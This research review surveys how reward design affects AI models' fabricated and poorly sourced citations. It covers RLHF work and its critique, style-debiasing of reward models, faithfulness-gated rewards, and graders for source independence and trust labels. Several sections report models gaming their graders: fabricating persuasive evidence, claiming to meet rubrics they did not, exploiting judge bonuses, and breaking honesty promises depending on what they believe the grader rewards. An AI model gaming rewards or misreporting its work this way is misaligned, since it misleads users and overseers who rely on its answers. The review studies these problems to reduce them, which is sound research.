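Training raised the share of outputs people approved of by 6 to 14 points but barely raised the share that were correct. The models fabricated evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found it more convincing afterward. In one case, an invented statistic about open-access publishing persuaded them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correctness, the models misled people far less often.

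*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems in the code. It found that the reward models never saw the passages. The training program also cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The model could therefore do little to earn a higher reward except argue more persuasively.

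Chandna and colleagues repeated the passage experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering and gave the full passage to both the model and its grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the grader, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or try the other reward model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

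The original result is therefore weak evidence about well-run training. But the disputed setup is fairly realistic for graders, who often score cited answers without seeing the sources. The correction gave the missing text to both the model and the grader, so we can't tell how much the grader's access alone mattered.

Two other studies had results consistent with the original's. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made evaluators more satisfied but increased unverified claims by 55.6% on a benchmark about selling products, and by 4% to 9% on two others. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against a rubric judge increasingly stated that its answers met the rubric, even when they left out the requested derivation or explanation. Like fabricated citations, these statements earned the model credit for work it hadn't done. Regrading the answers with a warning about such statements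 in the prompt cut the average score from 0.83 to 0.42.

### An experiment that would isolate the reward

To show that the reward causes fabricated citations, researchers would have to change the reward and keep the rest of the training the same. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have developed a suitable method, though they haven't applied it to citations. They add one known bias to a judge's score:

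$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the favored feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The features were certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a small Qwen3 model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. It usually did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training. References often appear in good answers too, so a model might quickly learn to exploit a bonus for them.

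To study citations, the researchers could train several copies of one supervised checkpoint on the same requests. References would not affect one copy's score. Another copy would get a bonus for references whether or not they exist, and a third only for references that exist and support the claim. The requests should not ask for citations, because if they did, the bonus would also reward obedience. After training, all the copies would answer Naboulsi's questions, with and without a request for sources.

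If an unchecked reward causes fabrication, the second copy should fabricate more than the others, and a larger bonus should increase the difference. If instruction-following is the only cause, all three should fabricate at similar rates when asked for citations. The first result would show that such a reward can cause fabrication. To show that existing reward models cause it, researchers would also need to train copies with a real reward model, both unchanged and with its preference for references removed.

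The closest existing experiment concerns false claims in general. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) trained the same Qwen3 model with different rewards. Rewarding the model only when retrieved documents contradicted nothing in its answer lowered the rate of false claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%. Rewarding it for the share of its claims that were supported lowered the rate to 51.7%. The experiment shows that a reward with a factual check can reduce fabrication in a model that has already finished its usual training, but not that an unchecked reward caused the fabrication.

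Another possible experiment would change what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, using invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

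A version of this experiment for citations would teach one copy of a model that the grader counts references and another copy that the grader opens each one. If the second copy fabricated fewer references, the model's fabrication would depend partly on what it expects the grader to reward. If both fabricated equally, the reward could still have caused the fabrication, because training can make it a habit even in a model that has no beliefs about its grader.

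## Training that removes style bias or rewards supported citations

Developers have tried two main ways to correct rewards that can teach a model merely to look well sourced. One makes the reward model less sensitive to style, so that an answer earns no bonus for being long or confident. The other rewards answers for citing documents that contain what the answers attribute to them. Both can improve a grader a good deal, but neither trains it to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

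### Holding style neurons still

Each neuron in a reward model produces a number, called an activation, for every answer the model scores. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activations vary with an answer's style, then held those activations constant. They chose five features that a program can measure: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the answer's words that also occur in the question.

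They first ran 500 examples from RewardBench through the reward model and recorded each neuron's activation at the end of the answer. For each feature, they ranked the neurons by how closely the activation and the feature rise together, and selected the $k$ neurons at each end of the ranking. An automated search chose a separate $k$ for each feature. When the reward model then scored a new answer, the researchers replaced the selected activations with their median values from the 500 examples. With $m^*$ for these fixed values, the comparison of answers $x_1$ and $x_2$ becomes

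$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

This estimates how the scores would differ if the two answers had the same style. The reward model needs no further training.

In the paper's example, a reward model called FsfairX scores two explanations of why leaves change color. One is short and correct, while the other is long and neatly formatted but contains a claim that scientists recently discovered an "autumn hormone", which does not exist. FsfairX originally scored the wrong answer 0.016 higher, and after the intervention it scored the right one 0.063 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the right answer's chance of being preferred rises from 49.6% to 51.6%, so FsfairX still hardly distinguishes the two.

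The results on whole benchmarks were also modest. The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX (7 billion parameters) and GRM (2 billion).

| Pairs | GRM, before | GRM, after | FsfairX, before | FsfairX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of RewardBench's test pairs | 89.0% | 89.1% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Better answer is shorter | 89.3% | 89.4% | 77.9% | 78.0% |
| Better answer has fewer paragraph breaks | 90.7% | 89.6% | 75.6% | 74.9% |
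| Better answer has fewer exclamation marks | 85.6% | 85.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Better answer overlaps less with the question | 89.9% | 90.3% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| RM-Bench, better answer has the plainer style | 45.7% | 47.6% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

As Shinoda and colleagues emphasize, their neuron method avoids the usual trade-off, in which correcting for length lowers accuracy when the longer answer is better. But the method reduces accuracy so little partly because it changes little. Subtracting a penalty for each character raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% when the better answer was shorter, and lowered it by 1.7 points when the better answer was longer. On RM-Bench pairs where the better answer was also the more stylish one, however, the penalty lowered FsfairX's accuracy by 6 points, while the neuron method did not lower it.

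None of the five features involves references, credentials or any other sign of a source, and the researchers did not test the edited reward models on such cues.

### Editing the last layer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) covers more features and had larger effects. The seven features are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A scalar reward model computes its score as $r(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is a list of numbers that represents the answer inside the network, and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer. *BIASREDUCER* changes only $w$.

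The first step is to find where the network represents each attribute. The researchers trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, on about 54,000 pairs of answers to split the difference in $h$ between the two answers in each pair into separate coordinates. They reserved one coordinate, $z_a$, for each attribute $a$. For length, the training made the coordinate follow natural differences in word count and move in the right direction when a rewrite deliberately lengthened or shortened an answer.

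The second step calculates the direction in which $h$ tends to change along with the attribute, $C_a = \text{Cov}(h, z_a)$, and removes some of that direction from the weights:

$$w_a = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\, C_a$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new score has no linear correlation with the attribute's coordinate on the training answers. For each attribute, the researchers chose the $\lambda$ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than two percentage points on about 13,000 held-out pairs.

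The last step selects edits for a new set of answers. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, without using information about which answers are better. The stronger version of the method combines up to four edits.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies with the stronger version:

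| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard, where the better answer has the plainer style | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict, where people chose a shorter answer with no more formatting | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven kinds of superficial bias | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The middle row has the largest gain, but it is easy to overrate. People chose the shorter answer in all 1,000 of its pairs, so a grader with no length bias and no other way to tell the answers apart would score 50%. On average, the edited reward models stopped favoring the longer answer but didn't learn what people liked about the shorter one.

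All three benchmarks consist of cases where a style bias is likely to do harm, so they don't measure how much the edits hurt performance on other cases. The researchers state the two-point limit on lost accuracy but don't report how much was actually lost.

The effects of the edits carried over to training. Liu and colleagues trained two small policy models against the original and edited versions of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 then assessed their answers to 100 new requests. For one of them, a Llama model, the edited version cut the share of needlessly wordy answers from 70% to 55% and the share of sycophantic answers from 11% to 3%, with almost no change in quality. The assessment also covered unsupported confidence, the attribute most relevant to weak sources, but the paper gives no results for it.

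BiasReducer has had one indirect test on source cues. The edited reward models judged seven sets of pairs from JudgeBiasBench, including one about authority. But none of the seven attributes represents authority, and the paper reports only an average over all seven sets, so the bias toward authority could have fallen, stayed the same or grown.

Adding the number of references as an eighth attribute would treat references like exclamation marks, which provide almost no evidence about whether an answer is right, even though a reference to a registered trial does provide some. A reward model that had lost all sensitivity to references would no longer reward empty ones, but it would also give no credit for good ones.

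### Plain and persuasive wording after the correction

In the supplement example, suppose a reward model adds three points for persuasive wording and only one for citing the trial (again, invented scores). The plain trial answer gets 6, the persuasive trial answer 9, the plain seller answer 5 and the persuasive seller answer 8. The advantages, which determine what training encourages, are −0.63, +1.26, −1.26 and +0.63, in the same order. Training therefore makes the persuasive seller answer more likely and the plain trial answer less likely.

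If an edit removes the three points for wording, the trial answers both score 6 and the seller answers both score 5. The advantages become +1 for the trial and −1 for the seller. Removing a style bias can therefore help a lot when a reward model already scores better sources slightly higher, because the points for wording no longer outweigh that difference.

If the reward model had no such preference, all four answers would score the same and provide no training signal. When only wording separates the answers, the edit would also have to remove the preference completely, because even a slight bonus for wording produces the same advantages as a large one.

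Steering experiments by Mammen and colleagues suggested that language models represent expert-sounding prose and expert status in partly the same way. If reward models do too, the edit that suppresses their response to confident or technical wording might also weaken their justified response to real credentials. Neither of the two studies checked for this.

### Paying for correct answers only when the evidence supports them

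Rewards for well-sourced answers go back at least to WebGPT. GopherCite followed in 2022 with answers backed by verified quotes. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out that both systems learned from people's preferences about whole answers. Neither had a separate reward for whether the claims followed from the evidence, so an otherwise good answer could score well despite a poor citation.

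MedAgent-R1 has such a reward. It is a medical question-answering agent built on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. It searches clinical guidelines, drug information, a medical database and research abstracts, then writes a summary of the evidence with numbered citations and gives an answer. During reinforcement learning, its reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\, r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{concise}}$$

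The accuracy term $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct. The next factor, the faithfulness gate, is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer with unsupported claims gets no accuracy reward.

To calculate $r_{\text{faith}}$, a small language model estimates the probability that each claim follows from a passage it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. If any claim scores lower or has no citation, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5. The term $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return relevant text. The term $r_{\text{concise}}$ penalizes frequent searches, because an agent could otherwise attach many passages to a claim in the hope that one fits.

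An agent that answers correctly after three relevant searches and makes three claims receives a reward of 1.61 if all three claims score 0.9. If one of them scores 0.2 instead, the reward drops to −0.09.

Chen and colleagues compared this reward with several others, each time starting from a model trained to imitate sample answers. In the table, a claim counts as unsupported if it has no citation or if none of the passages it cites supports it. They call these claims fabricated, but the cited passages exist, unlike the works in Naboulsi's fabricated citations.

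| Training | Correct answers | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for accuracy alone | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward without the gate or the faithfulness term | 74.8% | 28.5% |

Rewarding accuracy alone nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. In one case, the agent recommended a suitable diabetes drug but stated from memory that it had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The drug had cut those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The full reward removed most unsupported claims without making the answers less accurate. GPT-5.5 did the counting, and two physicians who checked 300 of the claims found about the same gap between the two versions.

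The gate accounts for a large part of the improvement. Without it, the agent still earned some reward for faithfulness, but it could skip the evidence and receive the full point for a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with passages for other questions. Accuracy fell by 5 points for the agent trained on accuracy alone and by 17 points for the one trained on the full reward. They take this as proof that the second agent uses its evidence. It also means that bad evidence lowers the second agent's accuracy more, although the test used irrelevant passages, and convincing false ones may have a different effect.

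### Weighting a verdict by the evidence found

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, had earlier used a similar idea for fact-checking. Their model receives a claim, searches a collection of documents up to three times, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. It also lists the evidence it relied on. The training data includes the right verdict and the pieces of evidence needed to reach it, so the reward can compare the two lists directly:

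$$R = R_{\text{label}} \cdot w_{\text{validity}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

A correct verdict makes $R_{\text{label}}$ equal to 2. The validity weight multiplies this by 1 if the model listed all the necessary evidence, by 0.5 if it listed more than half, and by 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ is the number of items that appear on both the model's list and the list of necessary evidence, divided by the number that appear on either. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model follows the required layout. If a claim needs three pieces of evidence, a correct verdict in the required layout earns 4 points with all three, 2.67 with two and 1.33 with one, provided the model lists no other evidence.

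In He and colleagues' training curves, models trained with the weight reached correct verdicts with complete evidence more often throughout training. Without it, one model's rate of finding all the evidence dropped sharply after 60 steps, apparently because the model had learned a shortcut to the right verdict.

The weight does not apply when the right verdict is "not enough information", since there may be no evidence to list. That makes this verdict a safer bet for a model that hasn't found everything, and may partly explain an uneven result. On a set of scientific claims, a trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got both the verdict and the evidence right for 90% of the claims with insufficient evidence, but for only 11% of the supported claims and 15% of the refuted ones. (For claims with insufficient evidence, the researchers relaxed the requirement to retrieve all the evidence.)

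### Declaring where an answer came from

*SOAR*, by contrast, rewards a model for being consistent about where it got its answer. In Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, "source" has a narrow meaning: either the model's own memory or the text that a search returned. Whenever the model searches, the system also puts the same query to the model without any context and records what it remembers. The model sees both results side by side and declares which one it used. The reward combines three parts:

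$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{ans}} \oplus R_{\text{fmt}} \oplus R_{\text{mat}}, \qquad R_{\text{mat}} = \gamma \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{Verify}(y, \mathcal{E}_{C_y}) = 1]$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is a bonus for following the format. The third part, the source-consistent reward, is $\gamma$ if the answer $y$ agrees with the evidence $\mathcal{E}_{C_y}$ from the declared source. By default, a program checks for agreement by exact text matching.

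Huang and colleagues measured how often the model's reasoning did not rest on the information in front of it:

| Version | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, an earlier search agent | 16.1% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| Two sources side by side, no source-consistent reward | 6.8% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Full SOAR | 4.1% | 1.3% | 6.9% |

More than three quarters of the overall drop came from the new workflow, which shows the model its memory and the search results separately. Adding the reward then removed a good part of what was left. The paper nevertheless describes the reward as the main driver of faithful reasoning.

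SOAR lets a model prefer its memory to a misleading page. In one test, the researchers replaced the correct search results with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, all of them questions the model could answer from memory. Average accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.9%, about half as much as it did for three other search agents. However, SOAR does not reward the model for choosing between two pages.

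### Supported by the seller

All four supplement answers would pass a support check on the five-point figure, because each cites a document that gives it. MedAgent-R1's gate would accept the seller's page as readily as the trial. SOAR's check would find the figure in the retrieved text whichever source it came from. Veri-R1 would mark the seller's page down only if it was missing from the list of necessary evidence, in which case the people who made the list would already have discounted it.

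The check might even favor an answer that cites the seller. The persuasive answers explain how the supplement works. The seller's page probably explains this too, but a trial report may give only the measured result, in which case the persuasive answer that cites the trial makes a claim its source doesn't support. The table compares both remedies using the earlier invented scores. The last column includes only MedAgent-R1's accuracy and faithfulness terms, and assumes that the answer key counts all four answers as correct and that supported claims score 0.95.

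| Answer | Original reward model | Style bias removed | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trial | 6 | 6 | 1.48 |
| Persuasive, trial | 9 | 6 | −0.25 |
| Plain, seller | 5 | 5 | 1.48 |
| Persuasive, seller | 8 | 5 | 1.48 |

Dropping the explanation would fix the trial answer, as the designers would want, but a policy model could instead keep the explanation and cite the seller. Chen and colleagues recognize that an agent controls both which evidence it retrieves and how it uses that evidence. Their extra terms discourage irrelevant and excessive searches, but a seller's page is relevant and takes one search to find. A seller can also word a claim exactly as an answer needs it, while a careful trial report adds qualifications. None of the three studies tested whether rewarding supported citations pushes models toward sellers' pages.

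Support and reliability therefore need separate signals. A support check can detect a misquotation of the trial, but it can't distinguish a faithful quotation of the trial from a faithful quotation of the seller. The trial quotation deserves much more credit than the seller quotation, which deserves only slightly more than the misquotation, since the misquotation is no evidence for the claim.

Adding the two signals would let perfect support make up for a bad source, much as a correct answer made up for unsupported claims when MedAgent-R1 had no gate. A gate that rejected every unreliable source would be too strict, because an answer can use such a source honestly.

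### Why check support first

There is still a good case for starting with whether a cited page supports a claim, because a grader can judge that from the page and the claim alone. The two physicians who checked MedAgent-R1's claims agreed closely (0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People would probably agree less about how much to trust a website.

Checking support also takes little compute. MedAgent-R1's checker is a small model that runs without calling an outside service. On 200 test pairs, it caught 84% of the unsupported claims, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Leung and colleagues found that larger AI judges also make mistakes at this task. However, a developer can measure those mistakes by having people read the same pages.

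A source's reliability doesn't matter much if the source never said what the answer attributes to it. A reader who follows a supported citation to a seller's page can at least see that a seller wrote it. The training may also have wider benefits. On a test of medical advice, the full reward raised MedAgent-R1's safety score, as graded by GPT-5.5, by 13 points out of 100 compared with rewarding accuracy alone.

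This defense works best when somebody has already vetted the documents. MedAgent-R1's guidelines come from major medical societies, He and colleagues assume "a trusted corpus", and Huang and colleagues rely mainly on Wikipedia and leave malicious misinformation to future work. The people who chose the documents in collections like these have already filtered out much of the unreliable material, but an agent that searches the open web doesn't have the benefit of that filtering.

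## Training graders to weigh the reliability and independence of sources

An agent that searches the open web finds pages that copy or contradict one another and differ in reliability. Two studies from autumn 2026 trained models to deal with such pages. One rewarded answers for using independent sources and for weighing authority when sources disagree. The other, whose aim partly conflicts with the first, trained fact-checkers to keep the same verdict when only a source's trust label changes.

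### Six checks on an answer's evidence

A reward based only on whether an answer is correct ignores the quality of its evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four answers that would all earn full marks under such a reward because each correctly states the year 1945. The first cites two independent sources, and the second cites three pages that repeat a single report. The third ignores a retrieved page that conflicts with the answer, and the fourth cites a conflicting page as if it supported the answer.

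Their framework, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG), gives the grader the question, all the retrieved documents, and the answer with its citations. Each document comes with its web address, publication date and an authority level. The grader works through up to six layers and stops at the first one that the answer fails:

| Layer | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a retrieved document on the right subject for its main claim |
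| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim |
| 3 | Draw that support from at least two evidence roots |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the documents |
| 5, if the documents agree | Neither overstate nor understate them |
| 5, if they conflict | Say which source takes which position |
| 6, only if they conflict | Weigh the sources' authority, recency and consistency |

The label is the number of the failed layer, or 7 if the answer passes every layer that applies to it.

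Suppose a search about the blood-pressure supplement returns four pages. The seller reports a five-point drop among its customers, and a blog repeats that figure. A recent registered trial also finds a five-point drop, while an old magazine column states that the supplement does nothing. An answer that reports the drop and cites the seller and the blog passes the first two layers but gets label 3, because both pages have the same evidence root.

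An answer that cites the trial instead of the blog passes layer 3 but gets label 4 because it ignores the column. Adding "some sources disagree" raises the label to 5. To reach layer 6, the answer must state that the seller and the trial report a drop and the column denies it. An answer that then sides with the seller for having the most detailed page gets label 6, and one that relies on the trial for being newer and more authoritative gets label 7. An answer that declines to choose can also pass if it explains what evidence is missing.

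For layer 3, the grader looks for signs of copying, such as identical wording, identical figures or a phrase like "according to the company". A page that only summarizes other reports doesn't count as a root. If the grader had counted websites instead of roots, almost every real answer would have passed, making the layer useless.

### An audit of correct answers

The researchers applied the framework to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao. All had already passed the service's own check for correctness.

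| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages, one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict missed | 32 | 12.5% |
| Sides of a conflict not named | 16 | 6.3% |
| Agreeing sources misstated | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources weighed badly | 2 | 0.8% |
| Passed every layer | 85 | 33.2% |

A third of these correct answers therefore cited several pages that amounted to one piece of evidence. These answers would have passed a check for supported citations.

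This isn't always a serious fault. If the question is when a company released a product, every page may derive from the company's announcement, which may be enough evidence by itself. But the extra citations still make the answer look better supported than it is.

The 12.5% understates how often the assistant overlooked conflicts, because grading stopped before layer 4 for 112 answers. Of the answers that reached layer 4, about 54 had conflicting documents, and 32 of those did not mention the conflict. The data is mostly Chinese and comes from one service, so other assistants may have different rates.

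### Constructing the training examples

Ordinary answers seldom reach the later layers, so they provide few examples for training a grader on them. One set of answers by the small model Qwen3-8B yielded 2,636 training examples for layer 1 but only 72 for naming the sides of a conflict. The researchers therefore constructed examples. They started with a real question and its retrieved documents, added documents where necessary (for instance, to create a conflict), and rewrote the answer so that it failed at a chosen layer or passed them all.

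A grader could learn to recognize the added documents instead of judging the evidence. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of stray web text found 90.5% of them with no false alarms. The rule found none after the researchers matched the additions to the style of the surrounding documents, placed them at random, and added the same number to every set.

Tone caused a similar problem. In early data, about 81% of the answers that weighed sources badly also used emphatic or absolute wording, so a grader could have learned to penalize the wording while appearing to be sensitive to authority. The researchers required neutral wording in later versions.

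The benchmark began with 1,856 constructed examples, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the intended result for 1,718 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then graded those 1,718 independently. Human experts removed 332 whose verdicts they disagreed with and 226 that were too easy, leaving 1,160. For 468 of the remaining examples, only one of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had agreed with the intended result.

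### Three ways to train the grader

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 17,477 single-layer decisions from 4,607 other constructed examples. One method was imitation, in which the small model learned to reproduce the reasoning of the larger Qwen3-32B on decisions that the larger model had got right. Another was reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct verdict. The last used imitation followed by reinforcement learning. These are the shares of benchmark examples to which each model gave exactly the right label:

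| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| Imitation | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 83.3% |

When the researchers used the same reinforcement learning on ordinary answers instead of the constructed examples, accuracy was 12.6 points lower for the 4B model and 20.2 points lower for the 8B model.

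Only one untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did better than the best trained ones. It labeled 86.6% correctly, but it has 80 times as many parameters as the 4B model and wrote more than six times as much text per judgment. Longer reasoning did not reliably help untrained models. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 59.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 50.1% at its highest.

### Effects on a policy model

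Zhao and colleagues then used the trained 4B grader as the reward model for Qwen3-8B. They kept the search results fixed, so the policy model could change only how it used them. An answer with label $y$ earned a reward of $(y-1)/6$, with nothing for being correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded answers to 512 questions from before and after 200 training steps:

| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
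| 2, one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3, one evidence root | 123 | 172 |
| 4, conflict missed | 63 | 110 |
| 5, evidence misstated or sides not named | 53 | 123 |
| 6, sources weighed badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7, passed | 25 | 50 |
| Mean label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

Much of the improvement came from learning to cite anything at all. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If it had stayed at 3.88, the overall mean would still have risen to 3.77, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

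The policy model improved less at noticing conflicts. Of the answers that reached layer 4, 39% missed a conflict before training and 35% afterward. (These figures include answers whose documents agreed, so the rate among conflicting documents must be higher.)

A policy model could also raise its label by exaggerating its evidence, for example by describing a copied report as separate confirmation. Zhao and colleagues propose a good test for this, using questions for which all the support in the retrieved documents has one evidence root. No honest answer to these questions can correctly get a label above 3, so a higher label means that the policy model has presented copies as independent evidence or that the judge has made a mistake. The paper describes separating these questions from the rest of the test set but gives no result. The share of all answers with labels of 4 or more rose from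 31% to 62% with the documents unchanged, and some of that increase could be due to exaggeration.

This omission matters more because Gemini was the final judge. It was not the reward model, but it had screened the benchmark examples, and the training examples went through similar screening. If Gemini tends to mistake certain copies for independent reports, the reward model may have learned the same error, and both would then give the policy model high scores. People did not grade the policy model's answers.

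The rewards also don't show that the answers became more accurate. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and Zhao and colleagues recommend pairing CSEG with a correctness check. They claim to improve the use of evidence, not task performance.

### Where CSEG ignores reliability

The reward depends on a source's authority only when the documents conflict and the answer states that they do. Each of the four original supplement answers cites one source, so all four would get label 2 and a reward of 0.17, even though one cites the trial and another cites the seller's page.

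An answer that cites two independent sellers could get label 7 if it describes the sellers' claims accurately and no retrieved page disagrees. But in the model of testimony, one source with $r = 0.8$ can justify more belief (0.90) than two independent sources with $r = 0.2$ (0.69). So CSEG would give a much lower reward to the better-supported answer.

An earlier version also applied layer 6 when sources agreed. The final version skips the layer in that case, although the layer's prompt still contains instructions for it, such as failing answers that are overconfident about weak evidence. Applying layer 6 to agreeing sources again would help with the two sellers, but an answer that relied on one excellent trial would still stop at layer 2.

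When the documents do conflict, the grader relies on the authority levels supplied with them and on a ranking in the prompt, which puts official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, companies and personal blogs. This order is sensible for the supplement, but it is the kind of fixed ranking that Schuster and colleagues reject. The reward model has learned to apply a ranking of sources without checking whether each source deserves its place.

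### Changing only the trust label

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied models that receive a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a source name and a label that rates the source as high, medium, low or unknown. The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. It also states its confidence and whether it needs to search further.

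The researchers hold that the evidence text should determine the verdict, while the labels should affect only confidence and the decision to search. Their test, TrustSwap, swaps the high and low labels and leaves the texts and source names unchanged. It uses 1,584 claims from three datasets. The main measure, the flip rate, is the share of verdicts that change, counting only pairs in which the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap.

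The table gives results for the main dataset, AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. A reversal is a change between "supports" and "refutes". The last two columns show how many percentage points confidence changed when the swap lowered or raised trust.

| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Trust lowered | Trust raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | −6.6 | +7.6 |
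| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% | −7.3 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | −11.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% | −12.4 | +8.9 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | −14.3 | +9.8 |

Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons across all datasets and prompts, and so did requests for more search. But every model changed some verdicts. Veri-R1, the fact-checker that He and colleagues trained to find complete evidence, changed up to half of its confident verdicts in one setting. Su and colleagues used their own prompt format instead of Veri-R1's usual system, so Veri-R1 may change its verdicts at a different rate in normal use.

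Most changes were to or from "not enough information". For example, a trained model was 95% confident that two figures from the website of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the labels on both figures fell from high to low, the model switched to "not enough information". Reversals are harder to defend, such as one on another claim where the model went from 95% confidence in "supports" to 95% confidence in "refutes" because the label on a Facebook page rose from low to high.

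Training the 8B model raised its flip rate in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, although trust was not part of the reward. The model may have learned to use the trust labels as clues to the verdict, because every training claim with a low-trust source had the correct verdict "refutes", and every claim with another verdict had only high-trust sources. However, that shortcut would most naturally produce reversals, and reversals became less common on AVeriTeC. The whole increase in flips on that dataset came from changes involving "not enough information".

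### Attempts to keep the verdict fixed

The researchers' main remedy, trust-swap augmentation, includes each training claim twice, once with its original trust labels and once with them swapped, and keeps the same correct verdict for both copies. This breaks the link between low-trust sources and the verdict "refutes" in the training data. The model can still use the labels to set its confidence and guide its search, because the reward doesn't restrict either.

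They compared it with a prompt that stated the rule, with rewards for trust-appropriate confidence and search, and with a consistency reward for giving the correct verdict under both sets of labels. These are the changes in the trained 4B model's flip rate on AVeriTeC, in percentage points. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Mitigation | Change in flip rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt stating the rule | +11.1 |
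| Rewards for trust-appropriate behavior | (+0.8) |
| The same, with a reward for abstaining on weak evidence | (−0.1) |
| Consistency reward alone, at three strengths | (−0.2 to +0.8) |
| Label-swapped copies | −1.1 |
| Label-swapped copies and the strongest consistency reward | −1.6 |

The prompt failed partly because its instructions conflicted. It told the model not to let labels change the verdict, but also to search further instead of committing to a verdict when all the evidence came from low-trust sources. Almost all the verdict changes under this prompt involved "not enough information".

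Training on label-swapped copies lowered the flip rate from 8.9% to 7.8% without reducing accuracy or significantly weakening the effect of labels on confidence. The flip rate also fell in three of the other five settings. The method reduced changed verdicts by 1.35 points when the researchers removed all the labels, a change the model had not seen in training. Adding the consistency reward lowered the flip rate more on label swaps, but the resulting model did worse than the one trained on copies alone when the researchers lowered every label by one step.

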